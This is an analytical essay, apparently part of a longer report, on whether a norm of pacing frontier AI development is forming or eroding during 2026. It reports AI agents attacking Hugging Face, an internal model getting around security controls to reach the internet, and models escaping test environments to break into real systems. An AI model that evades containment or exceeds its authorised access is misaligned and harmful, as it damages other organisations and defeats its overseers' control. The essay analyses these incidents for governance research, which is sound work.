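Frontier developers usually publish a report on a new model's dangers and the tests they ran. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. It described the release as experimental and published a short report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, Time reported. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

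OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's company, released Grok 4 that July and published its safety report in August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

The strongest objections to the Grok launch came from researchers at rival companies. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic said it broke with industry practice. Barak acknowledged that he worked for a competitor but said competition was not his reason for complaining. Marks conceded that other companies, including his own, had problems too, which makes his criticism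 more credible.

A missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped a test, let alone that it skipped it because of a rival. All three companies also defended themselves in terms that accepted the expectation and disputed only how it applied to them. Google said that the release was experimental, OpenAI that the model was not at the frontier, and xAI's adviser that the tests had taken place. The responses are similarly informative about the norm, but they similarly required little sacrifice, since none of the companies seems to have lost a customer or a contract over a late report.

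### Scoring companies' promises

Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They took eight promises that companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023, wrote a detailed scoring guide for each, and rated 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

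Anyone can check the method's scores against public documents. But it can't distinguish a company that leaves its weights unprotected from one that protects them well and says nothing about it. Saying nothing may be sensible, since security details could help thieves. None of the eight promises was to develop AI more slowly, so a company could also score 100 per cent while racing.

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* for summer 2025 covered seven companies and 33 indicators. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI got a D, and the two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, failed. The institute cautions that voluntary disclosure is less customary in China, where developers already face binding rules. If so, part of the gap reflects different expectations about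 publishing and is weak evidence of how carefully the Chinese companies test.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published in July by employees of the leading companies, asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had more than 1,200 signatures when The Decoder covered it in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

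The employees asked only for the means to slow down later, although some news reports described their letter as a call for a slowdown. They didn't say that any developer was going too fast, and a company could have sped up immediately without breaking the letter's terms. They explained their request by saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The signatories disagreed widely in their personal comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that no one would leave unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start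 designing mechanisms for coordination before the government became involved.

Schulman's reason is the most relevant to norms. In Bicchieri's terms, a public list of 1,386 names can correct people's beliefs about what others in the industry think. An engineer at Google who privately favoured a slower pace could see that her managers and the chief scientists at competing companies at least wanted to make a slower pace possible. The list gave her less evidence of what they thought she should do in the meantime.

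Endorsing the letter didn't require a company to give anything up. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to a headline listed in The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. The newsletter also notes that days earlier OpenAI, but not Anthropic, had joined another letter, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, that urged the government to protect open-source AI.

### OpenAI's three decisions to hold back

#### August

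On 18 August, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI took these steps because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and its next model, Astra, seemed likely to reach the level of hacking ability that the company classified as critical.

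During the pause, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. The monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they are expected to stop the activity. The system adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. OpenAI also reported "significant costs and delays" to its research.

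The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported that Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". This is almost the opposite of Kaplan's argument in February that a commitment to pause made little sense unless competitors paused too.

The hold was short, though. OpenAI gave no date for resuming the work when it announced the hold, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the largest run restarted on 28 August, ten days later, and that the company began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), mocked the announcement as the latest fashion for showing off a model's abilities. Announcing that a model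 is too dangerous to train does advertise it, but a company that only wanted publicity would not need to rebuild its research systems.

The same week, however, the Financial Times said that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI denied this and said that specialists in each type of risk now reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Both accounts could describe the same reorganisation. An outsider would need to know how many people did the assessments before and after it, and how long they had for each model, to tell whether OpenAI had cut its safety work.

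#### September

In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because, Lotz reported, an internal model had got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. News emerged on 28 September that the company was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

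Holding back an announced, nearly finished model is stronger evidence of restraint than delaying one that customers have not heard of. OpenAI had announced a successor to its flagship model, and competitors were about to launch their own, when it cancelled the release because the model failed a safety test. A company that put winning above everything else would have released it. But OpenAI designed and ran the test and decided what counted as failing, so outsiders could not tell whether it would have applied the same standard to a model that was further ahead of the competition.

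### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, the head of its main rival proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that everyone slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems increasingly helped to build their successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been far more dangerous if they had been more capable. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

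He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, so there was little useful work to do with the extra time. Now, he said, there was useful work to do, and an extra "year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it says.
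2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't slow anyone down but could make later promises checkable. An evaluator from METR working inside a company can see whether a planned ten-week test ran for ten weeks, which outsiders have never been able to do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that, in the second step, Amodei wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards while governments worked on legislation, because legislation would be slow.

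Amodei's essay comes closer to stating a norm than anything in the founding texts. He wrote that building AI too fast is "reckless", and that it is "incumbent on every frontier AI company" to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. This specifies an obligation and who has it, but he didn't say how much a company would have to slow down or what would count as a breach.

#### Who agreed

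The same weekend, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly noted. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That is a large exception, because Amodei's first concern was what companies do with new models internally, and a developer that withheld a model from customers could still use it to build the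 next one.

Meta was the most prominent developer to decline. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). So he rejected pacing but not the norm against corner-cutting, and he gave an example of Meta following that norm. Recording only that Meta refused would miss this distinction.

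#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

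The accord has broader support than pacing, since Meta signed it and Trump, who rejects a slowdown, sponsored it. This is probably because the reported measures cover how companies supervise their work, not how fast they do it, so a company could comply with all of them and still race. An external auditor could still help enforce the norm against corner-cutting if it is allowed to publish its findings. If it reports only to the board, other companies will learn nothing about one another's conduct and will have as much reason as before to suspect the worst.

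### The announcements of 30 November

#### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also wrote that Anthropic had already postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Anthropic had also held back the general release of some new models.

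Amodei called six weeks "substantial". If the nearest competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half the lead. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its decision. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of a sense of duty than the pauses in August and September, which followed accidents that any company would have wanted to investigate.

The second measure, the 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors, doesn't apply to safety and security work. Amodei described Anthropic's wait as a small first step and an experiment. He wants the law to impose a longer wait on everyone, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

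#### OpenAI's limits

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles. The first is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with limits that society could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

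They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI also decided to publish its perplexity results over time, although competitors could learn from them. That is a modest sacrifice, but it addresses a real obstacle, because nobody can keep to a shared limit unless everyone measures capability the same way.

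The text gives no figure for any limit and doesn't commit OpenAI to slow down before others do. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already mentioned a cap on how much frontier capabilities may grow each year, but the reason for urgency had changed. OpenAI now complained that it made important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It wrote that every frontier developer should be willing to give up superintelligence rather than surrender human control.

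The complaint about not knowing matches the trust dilemma in the earlier models almost exactly. It also suggests that OpenAI, after four months of public agreement about safety, still expected little of its competitors in practice.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day after it signed the accord. It restricted access to the model at first, and introduced three more models in November. Meta launched its new Muse models on 12 October. In China, Xiaomi released a model in September that anyone can download, though it scored well below the best American models. xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. The companies calling for restraint also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before it went public.

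On the available evidence, none of these launches is a breach. Amodei had said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and a company could have finished every planned test before each launch. But the launches show that the calls for pacing had changed little that customers could see. If a norm of pacing took hold, one would eventually expect longer gaps between frontier models, or at least companies explaining why theirs had not lengthened.

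The companies differed more in how they disclosed accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases in which models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic found three such intrusions by reviewing 141,000 test runs and announced them itself in July. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but nobody outside Google could have responded for four months, because Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

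#### Who objected to speed

Hardly any of the complaints about speed came from companies, and few concerned a particular launch. Amodei refused to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure. In its November text, OpenAI complains about other developers in general without naming any. After Meta's October launch, a journalist wrote that it had ended hopes of pacing, but there is no sign that a rival, supplier or large customer told Meta it should have waited. In July 2025, by contrast, researchers at two companies publicly criticised xAI over a missing report. Perhaps they found it easier to object because a missing report is easy to identify, whereas nobody has said what counts as too fast.

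Penalties for speed are even harder to find. The closest is Amodei's description of what he does when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible policy: he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He says this often makes those companies more interested in the same policy. Losing a good engineer hurts a company, so this could be a real sanction. But Amodei has a stake in this account, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear.

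Most of the criticism went to Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had announced the most restraint. It makes sense for people who fear the race to concentrate on them, because they are also the two leaders. A company that promises 14 days also gives its critics a number to attack, which they don't have for a company that promises nothing. Counting objections by company would therefore make the most restrained developers look like the worst offenders.

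### Too little?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop, and that Anthropic has offered to slow down to 85. He calculates that if it takes six more generations of models to reach a point where humans can no longer stop AI, waiting 14 days after each would gain 84 days.

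In September, Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. At 14 days per model, gaining even one year would take 26 generations. The legal waiting period he proposes comes much closer to that goal, because six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. Even this estimate is generous, since a company can use its older models for research while the newest one is on hold.

Anthropic answers that it may lengthen the 14-day period, and that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Amodei also rejects Häggström's preferred alternative, which is for Anthropic to stop regardless of what others do. He argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes that careful companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Häggström replies that someone who may be about to destroy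 the world should take any chance to delay it, without asking for guarantees. They disagree mainly about how likely disaster is if Anthropic continues carefully, which neither the 14-day pledge nor any other can settle.

Amodei says Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which its good practices push competitors to improve theirs, but concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, so the benefit of other companies copying them is too small to make up for the faster race. He praises the commitment to admit evaluators but says they have received less access than an employee would, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that required tests and risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to get around them.

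His point about access is the most damaging, because Amodei presented the evaluators as the way to verify everything else. It is also the easiest for Anthropic to address, by publishing what its evaluators may see and letting them say whether that is enough.

### Too convenient?

Others suspect that restraint serves the companies that propose it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei largely shares this concern, and wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

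A leaked draft of a federal bill, which Anthropic had shared with congressional offices, added support for the suspicion. The bill would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* argues that the national standard it offered in return was too weak. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company wanted any override to be narrow and would revise the text to leave states a larger role. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The criticism therefore seems to have had some effect, unlike most of the objections in this record.

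Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case that Anthropic's delay of pre-training is weak evidence of sacrifice. It accepts that the delay probably happened, because a false statement to investors would be illegal. But nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts, and the products that earn money now came out on schedule. The news on 30 November was also partly old, since Anthropic had told investors in October that it had delayed the work for more than a month.

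These objections are good reasons for outside checks, but they don't show that Anthropic lost nothing by the delay. Anthropic warned the same investors that safety measures could reduce its lead and its revenue. Amodei has also said that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably used up a large part of a lead of several months. The design of the waiting period also counts against the charge of self-interest, because it applies to models that advance the frontier. Under the same rule, a competitor that merely caught up with Anthropic wouldn't have to wait, so a company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose it.

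The table uses the entries from the earlier form. "Cost" means what the company lost, by its own account or anyone else's.

| Event | The company's account | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report, March 2025 | The release was experimental. | 60 British parliamentarians object. | None known |
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards, April 2025 | A rival might release a risky system. | No known penalty | None known |
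| xAI releases Grok 4 before its safety report, July 2025 | An adviser says that xAI tested the model. | Researchers at two rivals object. | None known |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Pausing alone makes little sense while rivals go ahead. | Critics object, but no rival visibly does. | None known |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Safety has to keep up with capability. | Some see a display of capability. | Delays, and about 20% more computing power for monitored work |
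| OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model did not meet its standard. | Rivals keep launching. | A lost release and a "real competitive cost" |
| Meta launches new Muse models, October 2026 | It had earlier delayed a model for safety. | Press criticism | None known |
| Google launches Gemini 4 Argon and three later models, September to November 2026 | It restricted access to Argon at first. | No known objection to its speed | None known |
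| Anthropic delays pre-training and adopts a 14-day wait, November 2026 | It wants to meet a higher standard of safety. | OpenAI proposes limits the same day, and critics call the wait too short. | At least six weeks, though its shares rose |

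## Distinguishing an eroding norm from one that never formed or is still forming

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In November, it delayed training its next model and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Taken alone, the first event suggests that a norm was eroding, and the second suggests that one was forming. A sceptic could say that there was no norm and that the company acted in its own interest both times.

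One year's record can't show whether a norm is eroding or still forming, because a moderately strong norm looks much the same in either case. A norm that rates 4 out of 10 today may have fallen from 8 or risen from 1. Choosing between the explanations requires evidence from at least two dates and a list, made beforehand, of what each explanation predicts.

### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | The norm never formed | The norm is eroding | The norm is forming |
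|---|---|---|---|
| Founding texts | They are vague or don't mention racing. | An early text or practice clearly accepts the duty. | Recent texts state the duty more precisely than older ones. |
| Excuses | Fast movers give none, or simply cite their interests. | Fast movers used to claim exceptions and now reject the rule. | Companies that used to give no reasons begin to give them. |
| Criticism of fast movers | It comes only from those who lose by the haste. | It used to be common and is getting rarer. | It is new and patchy, but spreading to people with nothing to gain. |
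| Imitation of slow movers | Others slow down only if they have the same problem. | Companies that used to slow down stop doing so. | Others slow down without a problem of their own. |
| Costs accepted | Nobody accepts more than pays off. | They are shrinking. | They are growing from almost nothing. |

The founding texts are evidence against erosion among governments, since none of them shows governments accepting a duty not to race. In Seoul, companies did accept a duty to stop if they couldn't keep risks below their own thresholds, so a retreat from that duty would be erosion. Pacing isn't in any of the founding texts, and companies took it up only in 2026, so it has had little time to become a norm, let alone erode. One company can help to erode one norm and form another in the same year, so each norm has to be explained separately.

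Apparent imitation is the hardest kind of evidence to interpret. Anthropic became the second leading developer to reveal a pause about two weeks after OpenAI announced its August pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to product work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Although the timing suggests imitation, Anthropic's pause may have begun before OpenAI's announcement, because it had lasted several weeks and followed incidents that Anthropic had reported in late July. Both companies had also had the same kind of accident, so they might have reacted in the same way independently. A slowdown at a company that had had no accident would be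 much better evidence of imitation.

### A norm can bind people without changing what they do

Drivers stuck in a jam at 20 kilometres an hour are obeying the speed limit of 50, but the limit isn't slowing them down. The limit still has counterfactual validity, because anyone who found a gap and did 80 would be breaking a rule that still applied. But its **counterfactual effect**, the difference between what people did and what they would have done without the norm, is zero until the jam clears.

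For a delayed model, the effect is a simple subtraction:

effect of the norm = actual delay − delay without the norm

Suppose Anthropic would have spent four weeks of its six-week delay fixing security problems regardless of what anyone expected of it. The norm then accounts for the other two weeks. If it would have spent all six weeks on them anyway, the norm had no effect. Outsiders can observe how long the delay lasted but have to estimate how much of it would have happened without the norm.

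Objections and excuses are evidence of a norm's validity, while estimating its effect requires knowing what else was holding the company back. A norm can have validity without effect, or effect without validity. Showing that a pause was in a company's interest therefore means the pause can't be used as evidence of a norm, though one may still have existed.

### Would the 2026 pauses have happened anyway?

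Security incidents are the best alternative explanation for the pauses of August and September. But KTVU's list shows that Meta and Google had such incidents too, and only OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had paused training, so an incident alone was not enough to make a company stop. The incidents also differed in seriousness, and a swarm of agents attacking another company is a better reason to stop than a guessed password.

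Fear of liability probably contributed too. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk of lawsuits is a good reason to keep models off the internet during testing, but a less convincing reason to delay pre-training, because a model can't break into anyone's network before it has been trained.

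Companies may also have shown restraint because they expected regulation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August, OpenAI and Anthropic were dealing with a voluntary federal review process whose details were not public. Lotz noted that by the end of November, the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions were growing. A company that expects a law has reason to adopt a mild version early and offer it as a model. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests and long waiting periods more easily than a newcomer can. If expected regulation explains the restraint, companies should show less of it when a law becomes less likely. But expected regulation isn't entirely separate from a norm, because legislators may be acting on voters' belief that haste is wrong.

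The stock market mostly discouraged slowing down. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin argued that investors gave both companies a strong incentive not to slow down, and noted that AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay. Altman had said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, which could be a large sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, but this is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay. According to Tech Trenches, the index provider MSCI added the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. The shares had also fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), so some recovery was unsurprising. The listing explains why Anthropic disclosed the delay in October better than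 it explains the delay itself, because a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits.

A wish to protect its lead could explain part of Anthropic's November decision. In its October filing, the company said it had delayed pre-training to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of model weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anyone who stole the weights could quickly erase much of that lead.

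Anthropic was also well placed to wait. TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and describes its newest model as clearly the best available. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and made up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If protecting a lead is the main motive, Anthropic should become less willing to wait once a rival overtakes it.

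Together, these five causes could account for most of the restraint in 2026. They explain the pauses after accidents better than they explain the 14-day wait, which keeps the company from using its best model on its most valuable research. Even the wait could be a way to influence the coming law.

### Two tests for a single decision

Political scientists often use **process tracing** to find out why a particular decision was made. They follow the steps that led to the decision and check each explanation against them. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the most useful tests.

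Failing a **hoop test** rules a claim out, but passing does little to prove it. For example, a burglary suspect who was out of town that night can't be guilty, but thousands of innocent people were in town too. Passing a **smoking-gun test** nearly proves a claim, but failing doesn't rule it out. Finding the stolen necklace in the suspect's flat would nearly prove his guilt, but not finding it wouldn't clear him, because he could have sold it.

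With invented numbers, and starting from a 50 per cent belief in the claim, the difference looks like this:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The claim to test is that a company held back partly because it believed others thought it should. A chief executive who would have waited even if everyone else had thought waiting foolish is not an example of this, because she is following her conscience rather than a norm.

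The claim has to pass at least two hoop tests. The expectation must have existed before the company decided, and the company must have done more than its own interests clearly required. A smoking gun would be a private record from before the decision showing that managers chose a longer delay than their security staff had asked for because they thought other developers would otherwise consider them reckless.

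#### OpenAI's September pause

This pause followed an incident in which an internal model got around security controls. The claim passes the first test because Altman had publicly agreed, about a week before the incident, that the industry needed to pace development.

It only just passes the second test. Only one model had caused the problem, but OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models generally. This might show that OpenAI felt a duty to do more than fix the fault. But if one model could get past the controls, others might too, so a prudent company with no rivals or critics might have done the same.

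No smoking-gun evidence has emerged that the norm helped cause the pause. OpenAI's later complaint that it didn't know its rivals' standards also counts against that claim, since people often stop following a norm when they doubt that others follow it. This objection doesn't apply to the incident as an explanation, so the norm's effect may have been small. The claim that the incident was the *only* cause also has to pass a hoop test. If it is true, OpenAI should have resumed full training soon after it fixed the fault, unless it found others.

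#### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic says no incident prompted this delay. It had made the decision by 26 October, the date on its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), about six weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. The claim therefore probably passes the test of timing, although the company may have decided some weeks before it filed.

The company's denial needs checking as well. According to NDTV, the same filing disclosed that four models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. But Anthropic had already responded to these incidents by suspending some cybersecurity evaluations and pausing riskier training, which makes it more plausible that the delay was a separate decision. The incidents could still have made managers more worried about security in general.

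The second hoop test is harder for this claim to pass because Anthropic's explanation changed. In October, the company told investors that its reason was the risk of theft. In November, Amodei cited a higher standard of safety, including better alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). Both reasons can be true, since a stolen model is dangerous to everyone, but a company with no sense of duty would also protect its most valuable property. A plan from before the filing that made alignment work a condition for starting pre-training would be strong evidence of the wider motive, though it would not show that other people's expectations influenced it.

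Anthropic's 14-day wait is better evidence that someone was trying to create a norm than that an existing norm had restrained the company. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown but stopped short of a unilateral pause, The Next Web reported. TheZvi read the October filing as saying that the company would not pace the frontier on its own. Five weeks later, it adopted the wait without first asking rivals to match it. Amodei presented this as a first step towards rules for everyone, which makes him a norm entrepreneur in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense.

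### An illustrative Bayesian comparison

Bayes' rule can combine several pieces of evidence. One multiplies each explanation's prior probability by how likely each observation would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The numbers below are illustrative guesses, and the three explanations start out equally probable.

| Observation | Never formed | Eroding | Forming |
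|---|---|---|---|
| A leading government openly rejects restraint | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A company accepts a costly delay and justifies it by safety | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fast rivals face no penalty | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.054 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Result | about 22% | about 40% | about 37% |

The first observation counts most against a forming norm, and the second counts most in its favour. The third barely helps distinguish the three explanations, because penalties are rare under all of them. Together, the observations slightly favour erosion.

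The lead for "eroding" depends on the guess that a costly delay has a probability of 0.2 under erosion. If the probability is 0.1, "forming" leads with about 47 per cent, followed by "never formed" with 28 and "eroding" with 25. Either value is defensible, since companies might keep accepting some costly delays while a norm weakens, or might stop early. The calculation doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it does show which assumption people should debate.

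#### Why the observations are not independent

Multiplying the numbers assumes that, under a given explanation, one observation doesn't make another more or less likely. That assumption fails here because if the American government rejects a slowdown, its regulators are unlikely to penalise fast companies, and other companies may hesitate to criticise what the president supports. Suppose that, after such a rejection, the chance of seeing no penalty is 0.9 under every explanation. The third observation then has no effect, and the results become 17, 40 and 43 per cent, with "forming" narrowly ahead.

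Counting related events separately distorts the result even more. If someone entered the costly delay three times, for OpenAI's pauses in August and September and Anthropic's delay in November, the probability that a norm is forming would jump to about 83 per cent. But accidents with similar causes prompted the first two, and all three decisions came amid growing public alarm. It is safer to treat closely connected events as one observation and ask how likely the whole group would be under each explanation.

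### Separate verdicts for states and companies

The example also mixes two groups, because the first observation is about a government and the other two are about companies. With only the company observations, the same numbers give 17 per cent for "never formed", 26 per cent for "eroding" and 57 per cent for "forming".

For governments, equal priors are hard to justify, since no founding text shows that they accepted a norm they could now be eroding. If we start instead with 60 per cent for "never formed", 10 for "eroding" and 30 for "forming", the government's rejection changes these to about 69, 13 and 17. Erosion was the most probable explanation in the combined calculation, but it is not the most probable for either group separately, and an average of the two would not describe either group.

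These are only starting points, and some observations should change them. Setting a date by which to expect each observation makes it harder to explain away its absence.

| Group | Date | Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | By 31 January 2027 | Anthropic extends its delay because it hasn't met its safety goals, although a rival has overtaken it. | Forming |
| Companies | By 31 January 2027 | Anthropic starts pre-training with its safety goals unmet and cites a rival as the reason. | Never formed |
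| Companies | By 30 June 2027 | Google, Meta or xAI adopts a waiting period without a new accident of its own. | Forming, strongly |
| Companies | By 31 December 2027 | Several companies that had adopted waiting periods abandon them, and hardly anyone objects. | Eroding |
| Governments | By 15 December 2026 | A government refuses to sign the G20 leaders' text because it leaves out racing. | Forming, slightly |
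| Governments | By 19 November 2027 | China or the United States accuses the other of breaking their agreement on human control, and the accused insists that it complied. | Forming, for a norm on military use |
| Governments | By 31 December 2027 | The United States and China both impose binding waiting periods on their own developers. | Forming, strongly |
| Governments | Documents from before 2025 | Records come to light of governments criticising one another for racing and accepting that they owed an explanation. | Eroding |

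The fourth observation requires several companies because Anthropic's 14-day wait is so far only its own promise. If Google and OpenAI had adopted similar waits before Anthropic abandoned its own, and criticised it for doing so, Anthropic would be breaching a norm, but their criticism would be evidence that the norm was still working.

Missed deadlines are also evidence against a norm still forming, though weaker evidence than a clear rejection. If no other developer has adopted a waiting period by mid-2027, it becomes less likely that a pacing norm is forming. That would not rule it out, since many norms that eventually spread took decades to gain their first supporters.
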